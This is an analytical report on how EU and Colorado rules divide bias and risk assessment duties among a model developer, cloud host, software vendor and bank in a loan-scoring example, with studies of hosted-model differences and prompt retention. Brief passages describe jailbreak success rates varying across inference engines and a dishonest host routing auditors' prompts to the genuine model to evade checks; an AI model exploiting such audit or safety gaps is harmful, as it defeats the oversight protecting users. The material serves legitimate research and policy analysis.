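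According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code also requires a developer to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The developer must give the people in these roles enough money, staff, computing power and access to information. The roles are all inside the developer. AWS has some of the information those people need when it runs the model, but this part of the code gives AWS no role.

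Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system, here the vendor, to manage risks throughout the system's life. It must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test the software against metrics set in advance. The duty covers only risks that the vendor can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users adequate technical information. Being unable to retrain a hosted model is a weak argument for excluding its bias from this duty, because choosing a different model or removing names from the prompts is also a design decision.

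Under Article 27, some deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* page, this duty applies to public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, for most high-risk uses. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance, so a private bank must carry out the assessment for software that scores loan applicants. A retailer that ranks job applicants with a hosted model usually does not have to, although the Act also treats recruitment as high-risk.

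The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when a use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. One of its examples is the automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The controller must carry out the assessment. Here the controller is the bank, because it decides why and how to use the data. The vendor is a processor, which handles the data on the bank's behalf.

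The bank must therefore carry out two assessments of the same software. Both cover possible harm to applicants, but the rights assessment also covers issues such as discrimination and access to credit, even where there is no privacy problem. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) reduced the paperwork by allowing the bank to refer to or copy parts of its data protection assessment in the rights assessment.

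Neither law sets out how to weigh one right against another. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for EU-funded researchers that rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, without numerical scores or averages. This makes sense for lending, because a good result on privacy could otherwise hide a bad one on discrimination. The method appears to come from an advice note, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), which is not official EU guidance and would not bind a bank.

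### The draft template and the model underneath

The bank will have to write its rights assessment on an official form. The European Commission published a draft of the form on 16 November 2026, with a notice explaining who must do the assessment, when, and how it relates to the duties of the system's provider. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until 15 January 2027 and asks deployers to volunteer to test the form on their own systems. Banks must use the final version from 2 December 2027 and send the results to their market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act's rules on AI systems.

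The draft follows the structure of Article 27(1), which lists six things that a deployer must describe:

1. the processes in which it will use the system;
2. how long and how often it will use the system;
3. the groups of people likely to be affected;
4. the specific risks of harm to those groups, taking into account what the system's provider has disclosed;
5. the arrangements for human oversight;
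6. what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

None of these items concerns the model inside the system, the model's developer or the host. A bank using such a form would cover the model only under the fourth item, and only as far as the vendor had described it. Two banks could submit nearly identical assessments of software built on different models. If a market surveillance authority later learned of a fault in one model, it could not search the forms to find the affected banks.

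MediaLaws' unofficial *Pre-deployment Questionnaire* (2025) asks whether a system has a generative AI component and whether that component presents systemic risks as the Act defines them. A bank that did not know which model its vendor used could not answer, and would have to ask the vendor. The Commission could get the same effect, and more useful answers, with one question about the model's name, its version and the company running it.

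In similar cases, a deployer may also rely on previous rights assessments or on impact assessments by the system's provider, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*. The deployer must update the information if any of the elements changes. A new model inside the vendor's software would probably change the risks in the fourth item, but the bank can act only if it knows about the change.

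### What the developer must disclose

A model's provider must prepare two sets of documents. One is for companies that build the model into their systems, and Annex XII lists its minimum contents. The other is a fuller technical file, described in Annex XI, which authorities can request.

The Annex XII package mainly describes the model and how to connect to it. It must include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, release date, methods of distribution, architecture, number of parameters and licence. According to the European Commission's *Annex XII* page, it must also cover the technical means needed for integration, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type, origin and curation of the training data.

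| Information | Annex XII package for system builders | Annex XI file for authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, use policy and licence | Yes | Yes |
| Type and origin of the training data | Yes | Yes, in more detail |
| Methods for detecting bias in the training data | Not listed | Yes |
| Computing power and energy used | Not listed | Yes |
| Results of evaluations | Not listed | For models with systemic risk |

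The vendor could do without the energy figures, but it would want the bias detection methods and evaluation results for its Article 9 work, and the minimum list for system builders includes neither. The vendor can argue for more because Annex XII sets only a minimum. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that the package must be sufficient for a system builder to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet its own obligations under the Act. A vendor that must look for discrimination could reasonably claim that it needs the developer's bias tests. The developer could answer that the Act also protects its trade secrets. A written agreement under Article 25(4) is the natural place to settle this, if the vendor can get one.

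Authorities can obtain more information, though indirectly. Under the transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), developers release information meant for authorities only when the AI Office requests it. A national authority checking the vendor's software has to ask the AI Office, which then asks the developer. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and can cover only what is strictly necessary. The code mentions the case where one company provides the high-risk system and another provides the model. After a complaint, the authority might therefore learn something from the file that the vendor could not learn before putting the software on sale.

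Developers of open-weight models do not have to produce either set of documents if the model has a free and open-source licence and poses no systemic risk. The exemption makes sense for a university that publishes a small model, since it would otherwise have to produce documents for strangers. But it also applies when a large company publishes a model that hosts then sell to banks. The reason for the exemption seems to be that anyone can examine an open model. A vendor can test the weights as much as it likes, but they do not reveal which data the developer used or which biases the developer already knew about.

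### Getting documents past the host

The Act requires the developer to "make available" the Annex XII package to companies that intend to integrate the model. It does not specify how the package should reach a vendor that gets the model from a host, and no rule clearly requires the host to pass it on. On a reading favourable to the developer, publishing the package on a website is enough. The vendor can then find it itself, and the host needs only to link to it, as IONOS does.

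Publication works less well when the developer considers part of the package confidential and shares that part only with companies that sign an agreement. On Bedrock, a vendor that uses Claude has a contract with Anthropic and can ask it for the documents directly. A vendor that uses a model sold by AWS itself may have no contact with the developer. If the developer sends the documents to AWS under a confidentiality agreement, AWS might not be allowed to share them.

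Who must help the vendor depends on the host's legal status. If the host is only a sales channel, the vendor must deal with the developer. If the hosted service is an AI system, as IONOS argues, the host would normally owe the vendor the help that Article 25 requires from a system's original provider. That would help the vendor more than a link would, but only if a court or regulator accepted the argument. Requiring every company in the chain to pass on what it receives would bring much of the same benefit without first settling the host's legal status.

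The rules for passing information from the vendor to the bank are clearer. The vendor must supply instructions for use that cover matters such as the software's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. Under the Act, the bank should also use these instructions in its data protection assessment. So anything the vendor doesn't learn about the model will probably be missing from both of the bank's assessments.

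The bank must also monitor the software and tell the vendor about risks, and from December 2027 the vendor must report serious incidents to the authorities. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* notes that the draft reporting template for high-risk systems is separate from the one for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The vendor has no clear duty to also tell the developer about these incidents, so a developer could assess its model without knowing that several vendors had reported the same fault to national authorities.

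### Knowing every company that handles the data

Privacy law follows a chain of suppliers more closely. In July 2024 the Danish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU privacy regulators, how much an organisation must know about its processors' suppliers. The question arose partly from the regulators' joint investigation of cloud services in the public sector.

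The EDPB's *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) states that a controller should have the identity of every processor and sub-processor "readily available at all times", however low the risk. This includes each one's name, address and contact person, and a description of its work. The vendor should send the bank this list without being asked and keep it up to date. DORA's register, by comparison, includes subcontractors only when they support a critical or important function.

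The EDPB gives practical reasons for the rule. A person can ask who has received their data, and the Court of Justice has held that they are normally entitled to the recipients' names. The bank also has to react quickly if data leaks from a company far down the chain, and it needs to know whom to contact next if a supplier goes bankrupt or stops answering.

The bank must also verify that every company on the list offers sufficient guarantees, and it makes the final decision on whether to accept a sub-processor. It can start with the vendor's information, add to it where it looks incomplete or wrong, and use questionnaires, certificates, audit reports or site visits. It should check more thoroughly when the processing is high-risk, but it does not have to routinely collect every contract between the vendor and its suppliers.

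The opinion covers choosing and checking processors, not impact assessments. Still, a bank that followed it would know that its loan software runs on AWS, which counts as a sub-processor even if it deletes each prompt as soon as the model has answered. The bank's list of sub-processors would include Anthropic if the vendor used Claude in Microsoft Foundry, but not necessarily if it used Opus 5 on Bedrock with the default settings. The GDPR therefore lets the bank trace where an applicant's data went, but not who trained the model that judged the applicant.

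### The loan example, duty by duty

The table covers the case where the vendor uses Claude Opus 5 on Bedrock with the default settings and the model counts as posing systemic risk. "Empty" marks a company that has relevant knowledge but no clear duty to assess the risk or share what it knows. "Doubled" marks matters that another assessment also covers, and a dash means that the company has no real role.

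| Duty | Developer | Host | Vendor | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk assessment (Article 55) | Owes it | Empty: it sees how heavily customers use the model | – | – |
| Model documents (Annex XII) | Owes them to the vendor | Empty: no clear duty to pass them on | Receives them | – |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Empty, apart from a written agreement to help | Empty, apart from a possible agreement to help | Owes it; doubled, because the bank also assesses harm to applicants | Must monitor the software and report risks to the vendor |
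| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Empty | Empty | Must supply instructions for use | Owes it; doubled |
| Data protection impact assessment (GDPR) | – | Must help, as a sub-processor | Must help, as a processor | Owes it; doubled |

The host has a definite duty in only one row, and that duty comes from privacy law. This is the weakest part of the sales-channel view, because it assigns each assessment to a company that can do much of the work but lets the host withhold what it knows.

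Duplicate assessments do less harm than missing ones. It helps that both the vendor and the bank look for harm to applicants, because they have different information. The vendor can test the software on thousands of sample applications before the sale, while the bank sees real applicants, sets the score needed for a loan and knows how often its officers overrule the software. The overlap between the bank's own two assessments mostly creates extra paperwork, which the 2026 amendment deals with.

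Testing for discrimination also requires data such as ethnic origin, which the GDPR specially protects and companies often avoid collecting. Until 2026 the AI Act let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, in exceptional cases. The 2026 Regulation extends this to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. The developer, the vendor and the bank can now all use such data to test for bias, so none of them can easily blame privacy law for not testing. The bank still has to obtain the data from applicants, many of whom may not want to give it.

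### If the bank builds the system on an open-weight model

Now suppose the bank drops the vendor, installs an open-weight model without systemic risk on machines rented from a host, and has its own engineers build the scoring software. The bank becomes the provider as well as the deployer, because it puts a high-risk system into service under its own name.

| Duty | Developer | Host, which rents out machines | Bank, as provider and deployer |
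|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk assessment (Article 55) | – | – | – |
| Model documents (Annex XII) | Empty: exempt | – | Empty: no company has to give it the package |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Empty, unless it signs an agreement to help | Possibly an agreement to help | Owes it; doubled |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Empty | – | Owes it; doubled |
| Data protection impact assessment (GDPR) | – | Must help, as a processor | Owes it; doubled |

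The bank must now complete three assessments of the same software, and the developer does not have to give it any of the documents that would make them easier. The bank can count only on the public summary of the training content, which even an open-weight model must have. Article 25(4) seems to require a written agreement between the bank and the developer, but the open-source exemption means the developer does not have to write the documentation that would most obviously go in it.

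Because the bank holds the weights, it can test the model more thoroughly than the vendor on Bedrock could. To check for bias linked to names, it could take 2,000 past applications, score each one under two different names, and compare the results. It could do the same for postcodes or job titles, without asking a supplier's permission or sending applicants' details to another company's service. For finding faults that show up in the scores, this access is probably more useful than the Annex XII package.

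The bank also loses a second check on the software. In the first case, the vendor and the bank check it separately. In the second, the bank manages the risks as provider and may reuse that work in its rights assessment. Providers of credit-scoring software also check their own conformity with the high-risk rules, without an outside body. Unless the team that writes the rights assessment is separate from the team that built the system, the first independent examiner could be a regulator responding to a complaint.

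If the open-weight model poses systemic risk, the exemption no longer applies, and its developer must provide the Annex XII package and carry out the Article 55 assessment. The bank would therefore have better documents for a model that poses systemic risk than for a less dangerous one.

### Why bias is hard to measure and trace

There is more evidence from recruitment than from lending on whether companies can assess software from several suppliers. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews research on AI hiring systems. The researchers, at the Mila institute in Montreal, searched three academic databases for work on hiring software, bias and accountability. They also read audit reports and industry analyses, and examined the AI Act, New York City's law on hiring tools and Colorado's 2024 AI law. They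 did not test any hiring software.

Their main finding on measurement is that a system can discriminate even if each part of it looks fair, which they call "evaluation convolution". Suppose a CV reader, a ranking model and an employer's cut-off each let through 80% of the applicants from group A who reach them, and 72% of those from group B. A common US guideline, the four-fifths rule, treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. Each stage passes, because 72 is 90% of 80. But of 1,000 applicants in each group, about 512 from group A and 373 from group B get through all three stages, and 373 is only 73% of 512. Each supplier could therefore have an accurate test report showing no problem, while the employer's hiring process as a whole falls below the 80% threshold.

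Real systems can fail less predictably than this, because one part may react badly to errors in another. Sharma and Molamohammadi also point out that suppliers may use different definitions of fairness, such as equal selection rates or equal error rates, and that a system generally cannot satisfy them all at once. Employers often receive a short summary of a supplier's tests and cannot inspect the software, which the supplier treats as a trade secret. Job platforms may hold the applicant data that an audit needs but have no duty to share it.

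Finding the cause is even harder. If the rejection rate for one group rises, the reason could be the training data, the ranking model, the cut-off or a change in who is applying. Each company sees only its own part of the system. Suppliers may not keep old versions of their models, and employers may not record their settings, in which case nobody can recreate the system that made a decision six months earlier. Even a company that finds the cause may be unable to fix it, because the employer is accountable for discrimination but the supplier controls the model.

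The paper illustrates this with an invented employer that licenses screening software. Partway through the contract, the vendor buys the firm that developed the matching model, and the version in use no longer corresponds to the one in the fairness documents. When a recruiter notices that some groups are doing badly, the vendor blames the employer's cut-off and the employer blames the vendor's model. The audits had examined the parts only separately. The story is plausible, but the researchers made it up to fit their argument, so it is not evidence of how often such things happen.

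New York City's Local Law 144 provides better evidence. Since July 2023 it has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary, but it puts no duty on vendors. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite one study that found only 5% of employers had posted the reports, and another that examined 116 audits and found missing demographic data and unclear methods. Low compliance may partly reflect weak enforcement or employers who believed that the law did not cover them. But it also suggests that putting the whole duty on customers works badly when they depend on vendors for the evidence.

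With its suppliers' consent, an employer could audit the whole system by sending test CVs through it and comparing the results. The paper goes too far when it argues that nobody could do this even if every company cooperated, and its own main recommendation is a system-level audit. The audit could show that one group does worse, even if nobody understands the model's inner workings. The companies can often trace the cause too. If they have kept the old model version and the old cut-off, they can change one at a time and see which change brings the problem back. Sharma and Molamohammadi accordingly recommend logging the version, the settings and every update behind each decision.

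Cloud hosts barely appear in the study. It includes deployment infrastructure in the supply chain, but its list of the parties and their powers has no separate entry for the company that runs the model. The "platforms" that withhold data are mostly job sites such as LinkedIn and Indeed. The findings apply fairly well to a vendor and a bank, whose positions resemble those of a hiring vendor and an employer, but they are weaker evidence about cloud hosts such as AWS or Microsoft.

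### Colorado's change of course

Colorado's 2024 law, one of the three that the study analyses, was the first comprehensive attempt by a US state to divide duties between the companies that make AI systems and those that use them. It never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked the legislature to revisit it. In 2025 legislators could agree only to postpone its start from February to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026). On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes as a new framework for "automated decision making technology".

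In Colorado, "developer" means the company that makes the decision-making technology, so the vendor would most naturally be the developer in the loan example. The bank would be the deployer, since Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says the new law covers more of financial services than the old one did.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that make an important decision about a person or are a "substantial factor" in it | Those that "materially influence" such a decision |
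| What the developer owes the deployer | Documents on foreseeable and harmful uses, training data, known discrimination risks and limitations | Narrower information, on matters such as intended uses, limitations and risk mitigation |
| What the deployer must assess | Impact assessments and a risk-management programme | Nothing |
| What the deployer owes a rejected applicant | Notice and a chance to correct data or appeal | An explanation within 30 days, and more detail on request |
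| Start date | 30 June 2026, after delays; repealed first | 1 January 2027 |

Colorado's biggest change was to drop compulsory assessments, as a comparison in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* shows. Developers no longer have to keep a public list of uses or report known discrimination risks to the state's attorney general within 90 days, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Developers and deployers must both keep compliance records for three years.

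In exchange, the new law lets applicants find out more. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, a bank that refuses a loan must describe the decision and the software's part in it. It must also give the applicant a simple way to request the system's name, version number and developer, along with the types and sources of personal data used. The bank would have to get these details from its vendor, so the applicant's right indirectly forces vendors to give banks this information. The details may not identify the underlying model, however. If the "system" is the vendor's scoring software, the applicant would see the vendor's name and version number, neither of which has to change when the vendor replaces the model inside.

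The law also limits how far companies can shift responsibility to one another. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that in discrimination cases under existing state law, courts are to divide fault according to each company's share of the responsibility. A contract that protects a company from the consequences of its own discriminatory acts is void. A developer is not liable when the deployer uses the technology in a way the developer did not intend, document or advertise. This would usually protect the maker of a general-purpose model, since makers rarely advertise such models for lending, and would leave the vendor and the bank to share the blame.

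Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and companies normally get 60 days to correct a violation first. Enforcement may not begin when the law takes effect. xAI has challenged Colorado's law in court, and LawFuel reported after the signing that a pause on enforcement also covered the replacement. Once the state finishes writing its detailed rules, xAI will ask the court to block the law. The pause is to last until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The Trump administration has also tried to override state AI laws.

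Other states have not adopted Colorado's original approach. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. Texas passed a law that year that applies to both developers and deployers, but it mainly forbids them to build or use AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and it does not require private companies to do impact assessments. Illinois, much like New York City, regulates employers that use AI in hiring but mostly does not regulate their suppliers.

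From late 2027, a bank that used the same loan software in the EU and Colorado would face very different requirements. In the EU, it would have to complete two assessments, but the form for one of them might not require it to name the model the software uses. In Colorado, it would not have to assess the software, but it would have to give rejected applicants the system's name and version on request. EU applicants will have a right to an explanation of the software's role and the main reasons for the decision, but the AI Act does not explicitly require the bank to name the software.

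## What hosts change in a model and who can see how it is used

If a host is only a sales channel, customers should get the same model from it as from the developer, and the host should have little to do with how they use it. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether the models are the same. The cloud companies' own documentation describes much of the host's role in how customers use them.

### A statistical test for hosted models

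A language model picks its words partly at random, so two copies of the same model can answer the same prompt differently. A customer therefore learns little by comparing one answer from the host with one from the original model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared whole samples of answers instead.

The customer sends the same prompts several times to the host and to a reference copy of the model, such as the weights that the developer published. A program scores how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions where both have the same character. It then calculates a distance between the two samples:

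distance = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the host's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

Suppose the answers within each group match in 60% of positions. If a reference answer and a host answer also match in 60%, the distance is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0, which is what two copies of the same model should produce. If they match in only 55%, the distance is 0.1. Two samples from the same model can also differ slightly by chance, so the test checks whether the result is larger than the distances between pairs of samples from the reference model.

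In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints at nine hosts, each serving one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints failed, meaning that their answers differed from those of Meta's model at both full and half precision. Rounding to half precision therefore did not count against a host.

| Host | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that differed from Meta's model |
|---|---|---|
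| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Microsoft Azure, Deepinfra and Together | 12 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of a small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine hosts, Fireworks and Together, had disclosed any changes that could affect the answers. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together, which passed every test, but the team did not share the work with any host before publication.

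A failed test does not show why the answers differ, or that they are worse. The distances were only moderately related to differences in accuracy on coding tasks. The tested models are also old. The Bedrock result shows that a hyperscaler could serve something different from the published model without telling customers, but it is weak evidence about Bedrock in late 2026.

### Why the same weights give different answers

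More recent studies still find differences between hosts. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints serving gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Their overall quality scores differed by up to 4.8 points, and their scores on a mathematics competition by up to 9.5. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied hosted open-weight models in late 2025 and found that hosts charged similar prices for the same model but differed in speed, error handling and the length of text they accepted. A loan file that fits on one host might be too long for another.

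Li and colleagues did not test whether the hosts ran identical weights. They also work for AI Ping, the service that supplied their data and routes requests between hosts, so their employer benefits if customers believe hosts differ.

Much of the variation probably has an innocent cause, the host's choice of inference engine, which is the software that loads the weights and produces the answers. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that changing the engine often moved a model's accuracy by several percentage points. In many cases the engines disagreed on individual questions more often than their overall scores suggested. For example, if a bank's host switched engines, the model could still assess 90% of 10,000 loan applications correctly but give 600 applicants a different result.

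*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a survey by Pape and colleagues that compared one model across five engines (the software that runs a model), with the same weights, prompts and hardware. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by 16.6 percentage points, and the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, varied by 8.9 points. Engineers could correct some of the causes by changing default settings, but others came from optimisations that a fast service needs.

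The jailbreak result is a problem for the view that hosts are only sales channels. A developer tests its model's safety on its own engine, and the result may not hold on a host's engine. If the developer alone must assess the model's risks, its assessment needs to cover each host's setup, because some customers use the model only through a host.

Changing the engine does not make the host the provider of the model, because it uses no training compute and so cannot meet the European Commission's one-third test. But there is a case for adding the engine and its precision to the changes that hosts should log, because the developer and the customer may not know them.

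### Closed models and dishonest hosts

Only the developer and its hosts can run the reference test on a closed model such as Claude, since the weights are not public, but researchers can still compare routes to the same model. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) sent 70 prompts about blood glucose meters to seven closed models, each through two routes. Each prompt asked the model to judge whether the documents met a requirement, and Suzuki sent it through each route five times a day for two days.

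Twelve of the fourteen combinations of model and route changed their verdict at least once on identical requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more consistent through Bedrock than through Anthropic's API. Within a single day, it changed its verdict on four prompts through Anthropic and on none through Bedrock. The full text of its answers changed on 31 prompts through Anthropic and on two through Bedrock. Suzuki found no difference between routes for the other six models, but most of them varied so much on both routes that a small difference would have been hard to detect.

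This modestly supports the sales-channel view for closed models, at least on how consistently they answer. Suzuki did not measure whether the answers were right.

Suzuki also ran an open-weight model, Gemma, on his company's own server. Servers process many customers' requests together to save time, which can alter the rounding inside the model. With a setting that prevented this, all 350 answers matched the earlier ones exactly. Without it, the text changed on 58 of 70 prompts and the verdict changed on five. The setting made the run take 18% longer, so a host has a commercial reason to leave it off. If a bank validates its scoring software against "Gemma 4 31B", that name therefore doesn't fully describe what it tested.

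A dishonest host would be harder to catch. It could save money by running a smaller or quantised version of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that such a host could recognise an auditor's unusual prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that customers cannot reliably catch a determined cheat with software alone. It considers using a secure area of the chip to produce a signed record of the code and weights running there. The host would have to cooperate, so a customer could get this record only by contract, and a regulator only by law.

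Developers can also do some of the checking. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) mentions the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a tool that checks other companies' deployments of Moonshot AI's Kimi models. For closed models, the developer may be the only company able to compare a host's copy with the original.

### Three faults at Anthropic

A developer's own service can also have faults. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three faults that had made Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different length of text. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that this fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic put the peak on Bedrock at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the figure for Google's Vertex AI at less than 0.0004%.

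The other two faults came from servers using Google's AI chips. A wrong setting corrupted answers from three models in late August, and a hidden bug in a software tool affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic said neither fault reached the cloud platforms.

A customer's exposure depended heavily on which service it used to reach Claude. The routing fault was almost 90 times as common on Anthropic's own service in its worst hour as it was at its peak on Bedrock. This suggests that hosts run Claude separately enough to shield customers from some of Anthropic's mistakes. A warning about "Claude" would also have been nearly useless to a bank that did not know which service its vendor used.

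Anthropic needed weeks to separate the three causes, partly because users reported different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. The company has since promised more sensitive tests and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy. In the loan example, a Bedrock customer's complaint would probably reach the vendor or AWS first. If neither passes it on, the developer has less evidence for finding the fault.

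### Marks and filters

Hosts sometimes change a model's output on purpose, and the law may require it. In December 2026, IONOS began putting an invisible statistical watermark in generated free-form text. Such a watermark typically makes the model slightly more likely to choose certain words, in a pattern that a detector can recognise. IONOS tells customers that results are "no longer bit-identical to the reference model" and may differ slightly from those from the same model hosted elsewhere. Customers cannot switch the watermark off.

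Gao and colleagues showed that their test can detect watermarks, so a model hosted by IONOS might now fail it because IONOS watermarks text to comply with the AI Act. Anyone using the test to police hosts would need to know which changes are lawful and disclosed. Only IONOS can check a text for its watermark, although public authorities, journalists and researchers can ask it to do so.

IONOS's marking alters the words that customers receive, which makes it harder to regard the host as a passive channel. IONOS's claim to be a system provider does not depend on such changes, but only IONOS can document the marking's effect.

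Hosts can also deliberately add filters. For models that Microsoft runs for other developers in the older Foundry portal, a safety service can screen prompts and answers for harmful content, according to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*. If a loan applicant explained missed payments by describing domestic violence, the filter might block the text and leave the loan software vendor without an assessment. The model's developer would not know, and the loan officer might see only a missing score.

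### Who keeps customers' prompts

Hosts and developers can detect misuse only in what they see. The table covers several services according to the companies' documentation in late 2026.

| Service | Who keeps prompts, and for how long | Whether the developer sees them | Who looks for misuse in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 on Bedrock, default settings | Nobody | No | Nobody reviews stored prompts, as there are none |
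| Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock | AWS, up to 30 days | No | AWS |
| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google, up to 30 days; Anthropic also receives the data | Yes | Google and Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 in Foundry | Anthropic, unless the customer has zero retention | Yes, because it runs the model | Anthropic |
| Other developers' models that Microsoft runs, older Foundry portal | The models store none | No, though it may get the customer's contact details and usage volume | Microsoft, if the filter is on |
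| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | Google, up to 90 days, if its systems flag something suspicious | Google is the developer | Google |

By default, Google Cloud exempts customers with a master agreement from the logging in the last row. These customers are mostly larger organisations. Microsoft's systems and staff also analyse prompts to the models it sells directly, but some customers can apply to change this.

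Anthropic sets many of these rules even where another company runs the model. It requires data retention on every platform for its "Covered Models", which include Fable 5. Anthropic describes 30 days as the minimum retention period, while AWS and Google describe it as the maximum. When AWS reviews Fable 5 prompts because Anthropic requires it, it does safety work on the developer's terms. Neither the view of hosts as sales channels nor the shared responsibility model describes this role well.

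Customers agree to this monitoring by contract. Under Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, the customer instructs Google to store prompts and answers outside the customer's account for up to 30 days and to let authorised staff review them when necessary. If the loan vendor accepts the addendum, it is giving instructions about data for which the bank is responsible under the GDPR, so it would need the bank's authority.

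One employee of the vendor could make this change. Google asks for consent once per project, from a user with the right permission. On Bedrock, a single command changes the retention setting for a whole account in a region. AWS and Google both let administrators restrict who can do this. A careful vendor would use those controls, because otherwise the bank's list of sub-processors could quickly become wrong.

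### The privacy case for a neutral host

Many customers want the host to keep the developer away from their data. At its launch in June 2026, Fable 5 required Bedrock customers to share data with Anthropic, under terms that included 30 days' storage by Anthropic and human review. The security researcher Chris Farris argued that this destroyed Bedrock's main attraction, its neutral position between businesses and developers. Securosis wrote that Bedrock had gone from a broker to a "passthrough."

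InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) describes practical objections to the data-sharing requirement. Anthropic became a sub-processor, so regulated organisations had to change contracts, update their supplier lists and reconsider their legal basis for using the data. Healthcare customers had signed an agreement with AWS, as US law requires, but not necessarily one with Anthropic. AWS introduced the sharing setting in the same minute as the model, without warning security teams, and recorded changes to it in a different log from ordinary Bedrock activity.

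The loan applicants gave their bank statements to a bank. Each extra company that stores the statements could leak them, or a foreign government could order it to hand them over. Hosts seem to share this worry as customers. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* says Microsoft reportedly limited its own employees' use of the model because of the 30-day retention.

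Anthropic says it needs the data to catch new kinds of attack and jailbreak on its most capable models. This is a serious reason, because a criminal can spread an attack over several hosts that each see only a fragment, and the developer is best placed to connect the fragments. But credit scoring does not seem to need such monitoring, and Fable's retention rules apply to it anyway. A vendor can avoid the rules by using Opus 5 instead.

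The companies have since moved towards a compromise. AWS has taken over the reviews and worked with Anthropic to build Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which let eligible customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage, hold the encryption keys and choose fully automated review. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Anthropic plans equivalent controls for direct customers and for Bedrock, Google's platform and Foundry. "We helped shape these safeguards because our industry needs them," said the security chief of Wells Fargo, a large US bank. If the scheme works as described, it weakens the claim that a developer must hold customers' prompts to protect against misuse.

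### Who would notice a serious incident

Under the AI Act, the developer and the vendor must report serious incidents, but hosting a model does not by itself create this duty. Who would notice an incident in time depends on what went wrong.

If the software treats some applicants unlawfully, the bank and the vendor have the best chance of finding out. With the default settings for Opus 5 on Bedrock, AWS and Anthropic have no prompts to examine. IONOS also leaves customers to log requests and answers with their own tools. Anthropic recommends that customers of the Google-managed Claude keep at least 30 days of logs to investigate possible misuse. A rejected applicant may take longer than that to complain, and the Act's high-risk rules will require those who use the software to keep its logs for at least six months. The evidence suggests that the customer stays responsible for this kind of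 harm.

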